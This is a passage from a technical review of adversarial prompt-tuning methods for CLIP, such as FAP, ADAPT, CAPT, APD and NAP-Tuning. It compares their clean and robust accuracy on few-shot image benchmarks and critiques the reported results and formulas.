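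$$\Delta\mathbf{p}_v\approx-\eta\left(\|\mathbf{p}_t\|^2\,\mathbf{g}_v+FF^{\top}\mathbf{g}_v+F\mathbf{g}_t\right)$$

The last term moves the image token in a direction set by the text encoder's gradient. The text token also receives an extra term, $-\eta F^{\top}\mathbf{g}_v$, from the image side. Khattak and colleagues hoped this exchange of gradients would make the two prompts work together.

The benefit is small on clean images. Khattak and colleagues ran a base-to-new test on the usual eleven datasets with ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP that cuts the image into smaller patches.

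| Design | Clean accuracy, base classes (%) | Clean accuracy, new classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep image tokens only | 80.24 | 73.43 |
| Independent joint prompt | 82.15 | 74.07 |
| Coupled, text to image, one shared projection | 82.29 | 74.34 |
| Coupled, text to image, one projection per layer | 82.28 | 75.14 |
| Coupled, image to text | 81.37 | 73.25 |

Coupling adds about one point on new classes when every layer has its own projection, and about 0.3 points when all layers share one. The direction of coupling matters more, since computing the text tokens from the image tokens was worse than not coupling them at all. Khattak and colleagues attribute this to lost information, because the image tokens have more dimensions than the text tokens. But the text tokens can still take any value, so the cause must be in how training proceeds.

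### Independent and coupled prompts under attack

Zhou and colleagues trained AdvVLP and AdvMaPLe with the TeCoA loss at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under PGD-100, averaged over the eleven datasets.

| Images per class | AdvVP (%) | AdvVLP (%) | AdvMaPLe (%) | FAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.81 / 14.04 | 28.47 / 9.01 | 28.22 / 8.58 | 35.42 / 7.88 |
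| 2 | 32.87 / 13.20 | 37.22 / 14.18 | 34.18 / 12.36 | 48.17 / 14.05 |
| 4 | 34.13 / 13.08 | 46.70 / 18.80 | 44.05 / 18.07 | 53.38 / 19.59 |
| 8 | 34.00 / 13.77 | 56.64 / 26.62 | 54.65 / 25.78 | 62.17 / 29.51 |
| 16 | 33.59 / 14.28 | 58.62 / 30.84 | 64.24 / 32.98 | 65.32 / 34.61 |

AdvVP does not improve with more images, while all three joint designs improve steadily. With one image per class, the joint designs are less robust than AdvVP, and their clean accuracy is far below the 61.91% of undefended CLIP. In that setting, AdvMaPLe's clean accuracy on Flowers102 was 1.40%, compared with 63.10% for AdvVP.

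At 16 images per class, AdvMaPLe appears to beat AdvVLP by about two points of robust accuracy and nearly six of clean accuracy, but the whole difference comes from EuroSAT and Food101. On EuroSAT, AdvVLP's accuracy stayed close to chance. On Food101, its mean of 43.30% and standard deviation of 29.85 points are consistent with two successful runs and one failure. Over the other nine datasets, the two designs are practically equal. AdvVLP averages 65.1% clean and 33.9% robust accuracy, and AdvMaPLe averages 65.2% and 33.8%.

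*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* reports nearly the same robust accuracy on ImageNet for AdvVLP (22.38%), AdvMaPLe (22.40%) and FAP (22.33%).

Failed runs also dominate Zhou and colleagues' base-to-new averages. On OxfordPets, AdvMaPLe's clean accuracy on base classes was 38.97%, with a standard deviation of 34 points, and AdvVLP's was 60.67%, with a standard deviation of 39 points. Results for both designs also varied widely on DTD, EuroSAT and FGVCAircraft, as did AdvVLP's results on Flowers102. The table compares the averages for all eleven datasets with those for the six where the results were stable: ImageNet, Caltech101, Food101, StanfordCars, SUN397 and UCF101.

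| Design | Robust, base classes, all 11 (%) | Robust, base classes, 6 stable (%) | Robust, new classes, all 11 (%) | Robust, new classes, 6 stable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVLP | 32.37 | 36.2 | 21.61 | 27.1 |
| AdvMaPLe | 30.69 | 35.7 | 20.25 | 27.4 |
| FAP | 38.05 | 36.2 | 21.86 | 26.5 |

FAP's lead of six or seven points on base classes disappears on the stable datasets, so the lead comes mostly from FAP training successfully where the other two methods often fail. FAP is therefore more reliable, but there is little sign that a successful FAP run is more robust than a successful AdvVLP run.

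### Predictions that are consistent but useless

FAP differs from AdvMaPLe in its loss and projection direction. FAP's loss combines cross-entropy on clean images with a cross-modal consistency term, which penalises differences between its predictions for a clean image and its attacked version. When Zhou and colleagues trained a text-to-image coupled prompt with such a loss, some runs collapsed. The consistency term fell to zero early in training and stayed there, while the clean loss remained high.

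A prompt can reach this state by making the predictions insensitive to the image. If the text tokens push all the class vectors to the same point, every image is equally similar to every class, so an attack can't change the prediction and the consistency term is zero. But the model is useless, because it gives each of the 37 breeds in OxfordPets the same probability, and the clean loss stays at $\ln 37\approx3.6$.

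The TeCoA loss doesn't reward this solution, because it compares predictions for attacked images with their true labels. AdvMaPLe's failures with this loss must therefore have a different cause.

The collapse does more damage on some datasets than on others. Zhou and colleagues compared the two directions on DTD, OxfordPets and Caltech101 while varying $\lambda$, the weight of the consistency term. The text-to-image design lost little accuracy on Caltech101, which has general object classes, but it lost so much on OxfordPets, where the classes are similar breeds, that they call the result unacceptable. The harmful values of $\lambda$ also differed between datasets.

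The collapse typically occurred at moderate values of $\lambda$. This is odd, because a heavier consistency term should make the useless solution more likely. Zhou and colleagues' account of the collapse doesn't explain this pattern.

Their remedy is to reverse the projection. FAP learns the image tokens freely and computes the text tokens from them:

$$P^t=h(P^v)$$

They argue that this makes the text prompt less adaptable, so it can no longer drive the consistency term to zero. As with MaPLe, the projection can still produce almost any text tokens, so the protection must come from how training updates them.

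One of their experiments casts doubt on this explanation. In AdvVLP nothing ties the text tokens to the image tokens, so if free text tokens caused the collapse, AdvVLP should be at least as prone to it. Yet when they trained AdvVLP with FAP's loss, its robust accuracy on base classes averaged 39.04% with a standard deviation of 1.42 points, compared with 38.05% and 2.15 points for FAP. On new classes, AdvVLP averaged 22.48% and FAP averaged 21.86%.

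The text-to-image projection may therefore be the cause, since it changes the image tokens whenever the text tokens change. The experiment also suggests that FAP doesn't need coupling, since independent tokens did as well with the same loss. AdvVLP might still collapse at other values of $\lambda$.

### Direction and loss tested separately

Zhou and colleagues also changed the direction and the loss one at a time, in a base-to-new test that starts from AdvMaPLe.

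| Projection | Loss | Clean, base (%) | Robust, base (%) | Clean, new (%) | Robust, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image (AdvMaPLe) | TeCoA | 58.01 | 30.66 | 43.06 | 18.68 |
| Image to text | TeCoA | 57.96 | 30.10 | 43.73 | 19.01 |
| Text to image | FAP's | 64.81 | 35.26 | 45.01 | 20.25 |
| Image to text (FAP) | FAP's | 70.60 | 39.15 | 51.79 | 23.65 |

Reversing the projection changes almost nothing with the TeCoA loss. This would be expected if the reversal only prevents the collapse, because the collapse requires a consistency term, which TeCoA lacks. The new loss alone adds 4.6 points of robust accuracy on base classes, and also reversing the projection adds another 3.9.

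Zhou and colleagues attribute the second gain to a few datasets on which the text-to-image design had been unstable. The size of the gain is consistent with this explanation. Clean accuracy on base classes rises by 5.8 points on average, or about 64 points in total over eleven datasets, and a collapse on one or two datasets could account for the whole rise. On a dataset where neither direction collapses, the choice of direction may make no difference. The 3.9-point gain is also less than twice the standard deviation of FAP's results across three seeds, so its exact size is uncertain.

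Later designs have kept FAP's image-to-text projection. *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution*, a 2026 conference paper by Feng, Wu and colleagues, uses the same projection but changes the loss. The main method in *Learning What Not to Learn* prompts only the text, but the paper adds a version for both encoders that projects image tokens into text tokens layer by layer. Khattak and colleagues found that projecting from text to image gave better clean accuracy, so the better direction seems to depend on the loss.

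### Depth matters more than length

Zhou and colleagues varied the number of layers with their own tokens and the number of tokens per layer, using 16 images per class.

| Layers or tokens | Robust, by depth (%) | Robust, by length (%) | Clean, by depth (%) | Clean, by length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.00 | 56.90 | 71.60 | 82.60 |
| 4 | 41.50 | 59.20 | 75.50 | 85.30 |
| 6 | 49.50 | 61.10 | 77.50 | 84.40 |
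| 8 | 52.80 | 60.00 | 80.10 | 84.00 |
| 10 | 58.00 | 60.00 | 82.20 | 84.90 |
| 12 | 57.30 | 61.80 | 84.00 | 85.50 |

The paper's caption names StanfordCars as the dataset for this table, which is probably a mistake. The table's values are much higher than FAP's main few-shot results on StanfordCars, which are 54.23% clean and 19.23% robust accuracy with 16 images per class. The closest match is Flowers102, at 86.27% and 61.47%. Those results are still about four points above the table's values for the standard design (two tokens per layer and a depth of nine), so the settings may also have differed slightly.

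Whatever the dataset, depth affects robustness far more than clean accuracy. Between depths 2 and 10, robust accuracy rises by 39 points and clean accuracy by about 11. More than half of the robust gain comes from increasing depth from two layers to four, which adds only four tokens to each encoder. Robust accuracy levels off after depth 10. Depth may improve robustness because an attack's influence on the features builds up from layer to layer, and fresh tokens at each layer let the prompt counter it, but this experiment doesn't test that.

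Zhou and colleagues conclude that extra depth helps more than extra length, but their two tests have different starting points. The length test appears to start from the standard nine layers, which already provide most of the robustness, so extra tokens might help a shallow prompt more.

The length test also covers only classes that the prompt was trained on. Khattak and colleagues found that, on clean images, longer prompts left base-class accuracy about the same but lowered accuracy on new classes. The small gain in robust accuracy from using 12 tokens instead of two, about five points, might therefore not carry over to new classes.

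### What the joint prompt saves

The strongest practical argument for FAP is that it needs little data. The table shows the average results from Zhou and colleagues' cross-dataset test and the training times on a single graphics card.

| Method | Share of ImageNet | Parameters (millions) | Training time (days) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | 1.25% | 0.07 | 0.65 | 41.96 | 12.97 |
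| AdvVP | 100% | 0.24 | 49.9 | 46.58 | 25.21 |
| FAP | 1.25% | 0.42 | 0.71 | 48.18 | 25.06 |
| FAP, 12 layers | 2.49% | 0.43 | 1.43 | 49.93 | 25.39 |

Trained on a small subset of the data, FAP almost matches the robust accuracy of the full AdvVP run in about one-seventieth of the time, with slightly higher clean accuracy. On the same subset, however, FAP takes a little longer to train than AdvVP and has six times as many parameters, nearly all of them in the projection. Doubling the data and extending the prompt to all twelve layers double FAP's training time and add only 0.3 points of robust accuracy.

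Most of FAP's gain over AdvVP on the small subset comes from the joint prompt rather than from FAP's loss or the direction of its projection. When Zhou and colleagues tested on ImageNet itself, with 16 images per class, AdvVP reached 12.77% robust accuracy, AdvMaPLe 21.90%, AdvVLP 22.10% and FAP 22.90%. AdvMaPLe and AdvVLP use a joint prompt with the old TeCoA loss, so switching to a joint prompt accounts for about nine of the ten points.

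The text tokens may not account for all of the joint designs' advantage over AdvVP, which differs from them in other ways as well. Most of AdvVP's prompt is a border of pixels, it has tokens only at the input, and its learning rate is more than ten thousand times higher. The depth test suggests that having tokens only at the input could by itself greatly reduce robustness. Khattak and colleagues tested a prompt with deep image tokens alone for clean accuracy, but Zhou and colleagues' baselines don't include an adversarial version of it. Zhou and colleagues' results therefore can't separate the benefit of prompting the text encoder from that of prompting the image encoder at many layers.

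## Keeping the prompts close to the original CLIP

A prompt trained on a few attacked images protects the classes in those images, but CLIP can then do worse on other classes than it would with a hand-written template. *Learning What Not to Learn* measured this in the base-to-new test using APT, the text-only method of Li and colleagues, with TeCoA encoders as backbones. The table gives averages over the usual eleven datasets.

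| Budget | Text prompt | Clean, base (%) | Robust, base (%) | Clean, new (%) | Robust, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Hand-written | 54.38 | 40.07 | 55.57 | 41.64 |
| 1/255 | Learned (APT) | 71.45 | 55.30 | 43.97 | 31.68 |
| 4/255 | Hand-written | 44.51 | 14.62 | 42.16 | 16.14 |
| 4/255 | Learned (APT) | 58.62 | 27.40 | 30.13 | 10.96 |

At 4/255, the learned prompt nearly doubles robust accuracy on base classes but cuts it by about a third on new ones.

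### Overfitting to the training classes

*Learning What Not to Learn* also tracks the loss during training on Caltech101 at 4/255. The loss on attacked test images stays stable for base classes but climbs for new classes. The gap between this loss and the loss on clean images follows the same pattern. The paper calls this "robust generalization overfitting". It differs from the "robust overfitting" seen in ordinary adversarial training, where robustness declines on unseen images of the training classes. The difference between base and new classes appeared at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and with 50 to 200 epochs, though its size varied.

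The accuracies suggest that most of the damage is forgetting rather than a loss of robustness. On new classes at 4/255, 38% of the correct answers on clean images stay correct under attack with hand-written text, and 36% with APT. At 1/255, the shares are 75% and 72%. If these shares had not changed, robust accuracy would still have fallen almost nine-tenths as much, because the prompt gets fewer clean images right. The widening loss gap is compatible with this, because loss also depends on how confident the wrong answers are, and a prompt can make them more confident without causing more of them.

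The paper's explanation is shortcut learning, in which the prompt learns features that separate the training classes under attack but don't carry over to other classes. In a two-dimensional toy example, two training classes lie 3 units apart along an axis representing meaning and 6 units apart along an axis representing the shortcut. Adversarial training favours the shortcut axis because the classes are farther apart on it. The test data swap the two classes along that axis, and the classifier misclassifies every attacked point. The mechanism is plausible, but the swap makes the shortcut misleading, whereas a real shortcut might only be uninformative.

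An experiment on DTD, a texture dataset, tests for a similar split in real CLIP features. It uses adversarial training on the base classes to learn a matrix that extracts the part of each image vector most useful for those classes. On attacked images of new classes, that part alone gives 10.65% accuracy and the remainder gives 14.98%, so the remainder transfers better. But the complete vector reaches 18.48% in the paper's main results, so the part that helps with base classes seems to carry information about new classes too and is not purely a shortcut.

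### Target and decoy prompts

The paper's remedy is ADAPT (Adversarial Disentangled Prompt Tuning). Its main version prompts only the text encoder. It trains one target prompt and two decoy prompts, then discards the decoys, so CLIP uses only the target prompt. Each prompt is a sequence of 16 learned vectors.

Every training step begins by attacking the images through the target prompt. It then picks one decoy at random and updates it to lower

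$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decoy}}=\mathrm{CE}(\mathbf{x}',\mathbf{t}^{d},y)+0.01\,\cos(\mathbf{t}^{d},\mathbf{t}^{H})$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, $\mathbf{t}^{d}$ stands for the decoy's class vectors and $\mathbf{t}^{H}$ for those of the hand-written text. The decoy has to classify the attacked images while keeping away from the hand-written descriptions, which should drive it towards shortcuts. The same step then updates the target prompt to lower

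$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}=\mathrm{CE}(\mathbf{x}',\mathbf{t},y)+30\,\|\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{t}^{H}\|_1+0.05\,\cos^2(\bar{\mathbf{t}},\bar{\mathbf{t}}^{d})$$

The second term keeps the target's class vectors close to those from the hand-written prompts. The third, the orthogonality term, is zero when the target's average class vector is orthogonal to the decoy's. The decoys have a learning rate five times the target's so that they learn the shortcuts quickly. They behave roughly as intended, doing well on base classes and much worse on new ones.

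The next table shows the effect of removing each part, at 4/255.

| Text prompt | Clean, base (%) | Robust, base (%) | Clean, new (%) | Robust, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, no training | 44.51 | 14.62 | 42.16 | 16.14 |
| APT | 58.62 | 27.40 | 30.13 | 10.96 |
| ADAPT without the pull towards hand-written text | 58.34 | 27.37 | 34.14 | 12.54 |
| ADAPT without the orthogonality term | 60.19 | 27.56 | 37.52 | 13.16 |
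| ADAPT | 60.04 | 27.48 | 38.98 | 15.65 |

A decoy can influence the target only through the orthogonality term, so removing that term amounts to training without decoys. With only the pull towards hand-written text, accuracy on new classes is higher than APT's by 7.4 points on clean images and 2.2 points under attack. The decoys add another 1.5 and 2.5 points. Staying close to the original text therefore prevents most of the forgetting, while the decoys mainly improve robustness. Neither noticeably lowers accuracy on base classes.

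The orthogonality term constrains only the average of the class vectors, $\bar{\mathbf{t}}$, so it is not obvious why the decoys help. If the class vectors have unit length, the score of class $c$ is $\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{t}_c=\mathbf{z}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{t}}+\mathbf{z}\cdot(\mathbf{t}_c-\bar{\mathbf{t}})$. The first part is the same for every class and cancels out in the softmax, so the average does not affect the prediction. The term must work indirectly, by changing the learned tokens, which shape both the average and the differences between classes.

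The paper also offers a theoretical guarantee. It assumes that image vectors split into a semantic part and a shortcut part of length at most $B$, that the hand-written class vectors lie entirely in the semantic part, and that they classify a share $1-\zeta$ of new-class images correctly by a margin of at least $\gamma$. The target prompt's error rate on new classes is then at most $\zeta$, provided that

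$$\gamma>2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}+2B\,\varepsilon_{U}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$ is the furthest that any class vector has moved from its hand-written version, and $\varepsilon_U$ is the largest shortcut component in any class vector. But a hand-written vector has no shortcut component, so any such component must come from the movement, and $\varepsilon_U$ can't exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$. Staying close to the hand-written text is therefore enough to satisfy the condition, with or without decoys. The guarantee is also weak, because it promises at most the accuracy that hand-written text already has. At 4/255 that is 16% on attacked images of new classes, so the bound permits an error rate of 84% or more.

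ADAPT mostly recovers the robust accuracy that APT lost on new classes. It is still half a point below hand-written text at 4/255 and 3.6 points below at 1/255. It is also below hand-written text with a larger TeCoA backbone, ViT-L/14 (38.01% against 40.04%), and with a FARE backbone (20.31% against 20.95%). Its advantage is that it keeps the large gains on base classes while losing little elsewhere. About two-fifths of its average robust gain over APT on new classes comes from EuroSAT, where APT's clean accuracy had dropped to 11.95%, well below the 20% expected from guessing among five classes.

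The joint version, ADAPT-M, gives the target and each of four decoys their own coupled prompts. It does beat hand-written text on new classes, with robust accuracy of 17.76% at 4/255 and 45.89% at 1/255, compared with 16.17% and 43.34% for FAP. Training length may explain part of the difference between the text-only and joint methods. APT and ADAPT train for 200 epochs on most datasets, whereas FAP and ADAPT-M train for 10 and so may overfit less.

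Decoys add no overhead after training. On ImageNet, ADAPT takes 9.65 hours to train, compared with 5.83 for APT, and uses more than twice as much memory.

### CAPT's guidance from frozen CLIP

ADAPT keeps the class vectors close to their original positions, while CAPT constrains the probabilities that the whole model outputs. Yang and colleagues argue that adversarial training worsens the usual overfitting of few-shot prompts, because the prompts also adapt to the particular attacks generated on the few training images. They therefore train the prompted model to match an unprompted, frozen CLIP.

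CAPT's prompts are independent and sit in the first nine layers of each encoder. Let $p$ be the class probabilities from the prompted model and $p_0$ those from frozen CLIP. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(p(\mathbf{x}),y)+\lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\mathbf{x}'),p(\mathbf{x})\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\mathbf{x}'),p_0(\mathbf{x})\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The cross-entropy term trains the model to classify clean images, and the first KL term makes its output for an attacked image match its output for the clean one. This combination comes from TRADES, an older method of adversarial training. The second KL term makes the output for the attacked image match frozen CLIP's output for the clean image. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100, so even small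 mismatches add substantially to the loss.

The weight $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the attack's step size, divides the pull between the two targets. According to Yang and colleagues, it reflects how reliable each model's clean predictions are. The formula they print, once in the text and again in the pseudocode, is

$$\alpha=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{CE}(p_0(\mathbf{x}),y))}{\exp(\mathrm{CE}(p_0(\mathbf{x}),y))+\exp(\mathrm{CE}(p(\mathbf{x}),y))}$$

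This appears to do the opposite. The cross-entropy of a single image is $-\log p(y\mid\mathbf{x})$, so its exponential is $1/p(y\mid\mathbf{x})$, and the formula simplifies to

$$\alpha=\frac{p(y\mid\mathbf{x})}{p(y\mid\mathbf{x})+p_0(y\mid\mathbf{x})}$$

If the prompted model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and frozen CLIP gives it 0.3, frozen CLIP gets a weight of 0.75. The prompted model therefore has to imitate frozen CLIP more on images where frozen CLIP does worse. A minus sign in front of each cross-entropy would reverse this and give frozen CLIP a weight of 0.25.

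The code may include the minus signs that are missing from the paper. The printed formula could also be useful by accident, because it relies more on frozen CLIP when confidence is high, and high confidence on a training image may just mean that the prompt has memorised it. Yang and colleagues don't compare their adaptive weight with a fixed one, so there is no evidence that either version helps.

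### CAPT's gain in clean accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested parts of the loss on StanfordCars with 16 images per class.

| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 44.35 | 36.70 |
| Cross-entropy on clean images | 74.97 | 8.47 |
| Clean cross-entropy + own clean output | 73.88 | 33.24 |
| Clean cross-entropy + frozen CLIP's clean output | 75.69 | 29.44 |
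| Full loss | 76.07 | 35.65 |

Compared with plain adversarial training on attacked images, CAPT's full loss raises clean accuracy by almost 32 points and lowers robust accuracy by one point. Its benefit here is that it preserves accuracy on ordinary images, rather than making the model more robust.

Using the model's own clean output as the target gives 3.8 points more robustness than using frozen CLIP, though frozen CLIP gives slightly higher clean accuracy. Using both targets gives the best result, but the full loss is only 2.4 points more robust than the version without frozen CLIP.

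The paper doesn't state the perturbation budget for this experiment, and the full-loss result matches neither of its main results for StanfordCars with 16 images per class, which are 77.02% clean and 51.37% robust accuracy at 1/255, and 74.59% clean and 26.17% robust accuracy at 4/255. The comparison covers only one dataset and only classes seen in training, so it doesn't show whether frozen CLIP reduces overfitting to those classes.

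Yang and colleagues trained CAPT on 100 images per ImageNet class, with and without guidance from frozen CLIP, and tested both versions on ImageNet and ten other datasets at 4/255. Guidance raised average robust accuracy on the other ten from 17.5% to 19.7%, with gains on all but EuroSAT, where accuracy fell. On ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 21.78% to 24.48%. Both are relative gains of about 12%. If guidance worked mainly by preventing overfitting to seen classes, it should have helped more on the other datasets than on ImageNet, so it seems instead to be a generally useful training signal.

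Guidance barely affects CAPT's clean accuracy, which is surprisingly high without it. With 16 images per ImageNet class at 4/255, CAPT without guidance raises clean accuracy from the backbone's level of about 40% to 60.53%. *Learning What Not to Learn* reports 40.32% for FAP, which starts from nearly the same accuracy and also uses a TeCoA backbone, a joint prompt and 16 images per class. The two losses are similar, and differences in training length and in the weight of the consistency term hardly seem enough to explain a 20-point gap, so CAPT's clean results need independent confirmation.

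It is also unclear which model provides the guidance. All the methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison share TeCoA encoders, but the paper describes the guide only as pre-trained frozen CLIP. Plain CLIP and the TeCoA backbone would be very different guides. On StanfordCars, plain CLIP classifies about 60% of clean images correctly, while the 4/255 TeCoA backbone classifies about 10% correctly.

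### A teacher that learns with its student

In *Adversarial Prompt Distillation*, the guide is a second CLIP model that learns the task as well. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, start with two identical copies of plain CLIP and give each its own joint prompt. The work appeared as a preprint in 2024 and then at the ICASSP conference in 2026. One copy, the teacher $T$, sees only clean images. The other, the student $S$, sees only attacked ones. Each step of training updates both prompts:

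$$\min_{P_T}\;\mathrm{CE}(T(\mathbf{x}),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(T(\mathbf{x}),S(\mathbf{x}'))$$

$$\min_{P_S}\;\mathrm{KL}(S(\mathbf{x}'),T(\mathbf{x}))$$

The teacher learns the correct labels and also moves a little towards the student's current output. The student's loss contains no labels, so the student learns the task entirely from the teacher's probabilities. These carry more information than a label. For example, they can indicate that an image of a cat looks slightly like a fox. Only the student is needed after training.

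If teacher and student shared one prompt, the two losses would add up to clean cross-entropy plus a consistency term, much as in FAP. With separate prompts, the teacher can fit clean images without having to resist attacks.

Luo and colleagues tested their method, APD, on plain ViT-B/16 CLIP with a perturbation limit of 1/255. They used 16 training images per class and 16 prompt tokens in each of twelve layers. The table gives averages over eight datasets under PGD-100. APT-V and APT-VL are Luo and colleagues' own baselines, which use adversarial training without a teacher.

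| Method | Prompted encoders | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT-V | Image | 73.98 | 40.63 |
| APT-VL | Both | 72.26 | 43.90 |
| FAP | Both | 73.36 | 44.68 |
| APD, image tokens only | Image | 75.45 | 43.78 |
| APD | Both | 75.71 | 47.50 |

The teacher adds about 3 points of robust accuracy and 1.5 points of clean accuracy with image tokens alone, and about 3.5 points of each with prompts in both encoders. On the larger ViT-L/14, APD's clean accuracy is about 3 points higher than APT-VL's, and its robust accuracy is 73.10%, compared with 69.48% for APT-VL.

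These results also provide the comparison missing from Zhou and colleagues' baselines, since APT-V has deep image tokens and no text tokens. Adding text tokens raises robust accuracy by 3.3 points without a teacher and 3.7 with one. This benefit is clear but much smaller than the nine-point gap between AdvVP and the joint baselines on ImageNet, which supports the suspicion that AdvVP's shallow prompt and training settings account for much of its deficit.

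APD's average lead over FAP in robust accuracy depends heavily on EuroSAT, where APD reaches 44.9% and FAP 30.5% under PGD. On the other seven datasets, the lead averages only 1.2 points. Under AutoAttack, APD's robust accuracy on EuroSAT falls to 24.8%, so the PGD result probably overstated its robustness there. APD's lead in clean accuracy is more dependable. It is ahead on each of the other seven datasets, by an average of 3 points.

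Luo and colleagues also tested an offline version, in which they tuned the teacher on clean images first and then kept it fixed while training the student. This version improved only slightly on APT-VL, and most of APD's advantage appeared when they trained the teacher and student together. A fully trained teacher's predictions may be too confident for the student to match under attack, while a teacher that is still training provides easier targets at first.

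Feedback from student to teacher helps only in small amounts. As $\beta$ rises from zero, the student's clean accuracy gradually declines, while its robust accuracy peaks at $\beta=0.2$ and then falls. Above 0.4, the teacher's training emphasizes agreement with the student so heavily that the teacher classifies clean images poorly, and its probabilities become unreliable for guiding the student.

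### Which anchor to use

The model's own output on clean images needs the least compute of these anchors, because it requires no second model. But this output changes as the prompt is trained, so the clean and attacked outputs can drift away from the original CLIP together and still agree. In the worst case, they agree because neither depends on the image, as in the collapsed runs of FAP's text-to-image variant.

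Frozen CLIP doesn't change during training, and its outputs differ from those of a prompt that gives the same answer for every image, so the guidance term penalises that kind of collapse. But the term also trains the prompted model to reproduce frozen CLIP's mistakes. Frozen CLIP misclassifies more than half of EuroSAT's clean images, and on those the guidance pulls the attacked output towards a wrong class. A sensible weight $\alpha$ would reduce this problem, but the printed $\alpha$ makes it worse.

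A tuned teacher makes fewer such mistakes on the training classes. But it learns from the same few images as the student, and nothing in its loss keeps it close to the original CLIP. It could therefore become less accurate on other classes, and make the student less accurate on them too. The results in the table above come from classes seen in training, so they don't show whether this happens.

For unseen classes, the most direct evidence favours a fourth anchor, the class vectors that ADAPT takes from hand-written prompts. These vectors stay fixed, as frozen CLIP does, and the base-to-new ablation isolates their effect. However, they fix only the text side, so the image tokens in a joint prompt can still move the image vectors away from the class vectors. ADAPT's ablation covers only the version that prompts the text encoder.

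## Added modules and feedback between the encoders

A better loss changes what a prompt learns, but not how it acts inside the encoder. When an attack has distorted a patch vector, a prompt token can alter that vector only indirectly, through attention. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because researchers developed prompts for clean images and no loss function makes them good at repairing features that an attacker has corrupted. Their method, NAP-Tuning, therefore adds small trained networks that rewrite the tokens directly. Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting (CLBP), from May 2026, instead computes new prompts for each image by passing information from the text encoder to the image encoder and back.

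### Networks that correct the tokens

NAP-Tuning began as a 2025 preprint, and Zhang and colleagues published it in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in June 2026. It puts deep prompts in all twelve layers of both encoders. Before each layer, a small network called a TokenRefiner adjusts every token from the previous layer:

$$\tilde{h}^{(l-1)}=h^{(l-1)}+\phi^{(l)}\left(h^{(l-1)}\right),\qquad h^{(l)}=\mathrm{Layer}^{(l)}\left([\mathcal{V}^{(l)},\,\tilde{h}^{(l-1)}]\right)$$

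Here $h^{(l)}$ stands for the tokens after layer $l$, $\mathcal{V}^{(l)}$ for the learned prompt tokens, and $\phi^{(l)}$ for a two-layer network. If $\phi^{(l)}$ outputs zero, the token passes through unchanged. The refiner processes each token independently, and the two encoders have separate refiners. Ideally, if an attack shifts a feature by $\Delta$, the refiner learns to add about $-\Delta$.

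The training loss doesn't ask for this directly. It adds up the cross-entropy on clean and attacked images:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(p(\mathbf{x}),y)+\alpha(m)\,\mathrm{CE}(p(\mathbf{x}'),y),\qquad \alpha(m)=\frac{5}{1+\exp\left(-10\,(m/M-0.5)\right)}$$

where $m$ is the current epoch and $M$ the total number. Both terms compare predictions with labels, and neither compares corrected features with clean ones. A refiner can lower this loss with any change that helps classification, whether or not it undoes the attack. In the text encoder there is nothing to undo, because the attacker alters only the image. The refiners there just give the class vectors more freedom to adapt.

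The weight $\alpha$ starts at about 0.03, reaches 2.5 halfway through training and ends near 5. The model therefore learns the task on clean images first and resistance to attacks later. The same order fixed Zhou and colleagues' failed run on DTD.

### Where NAP-Tuning gains

Zhang and colleagues started from plain CLIP and trained for 90 epochs on 16 images per class, against a five-step attack at 1/255. The table gives ViT-B/32 averages over the eleven datasets at the same budget. These averages are recalculated from the individual results, because the preprint's PGD averages for the older methods are the same as those in its ViT-B/16 table.

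| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust, PGD-100 (%) | Robust, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens only | 55.6 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
| Independent joint prompt | 53.1 | 20.1 | 9.9 |
| Coupled joint prompt | 51.1 | 20.4 | 10.7 |
| FAP | 61.6 | 30.3 | 2.3 |
| NAP-Tuning | 69.1 | 44.9 | 44.0 |

The three prompt-only baselines look weak next to the results of Zhou and colleagues, who got about 31% robust accuracy from independent joint prompts and about 33% from coupled ones. Zhang and colleagues' training recipe may therefore not suit prompts without refiners.

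NAP-Tuning leads FAP by 14.6 points under PGD. Nearly a third of that lead comes from EuroSAT, where FAP's robust accuracy was 0.4% in this comparison, whereas Zhou and colleagues reported 39.73%. Another half comes from StanfordCars, Flowers102 and FGVCAircraft. On ImageNet, DTD, Food101, OxfordPets and SUN397, NAP-Tuning is ahead by only one to three points.

The refiners help most on tasks where they also raise CLIP's clean accuracy. On StanfordCars, NAP-Tuning classifies 77.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 60.2% for undefended CLIP and 50.0% for FAP. On FGVCAircraft, its clean accuracy is 48.2%, more than twice that of either. The share of correct answers that survive the attack on StanfordCars also rises, from 35% with FAP to 68% with NAP-Tuning, so better recognition of cars doesn't explain the whole gain in accuracy under attack. On broader tasks, the refiners lower clean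 accuracy, from 62.0% to 48.9% on ImageNet and from 80.4% to 60.2% on Food101.

NAP-Tuning loses less than a point when AutoAttack replaces PGD, while FAP's robustness collapses. However, *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* reports a much better result for FAP on OxfordPets, 30.19% under two of AutoAttack's component attacks, compared with 1.5% in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two versions of FAP probably had different training data.

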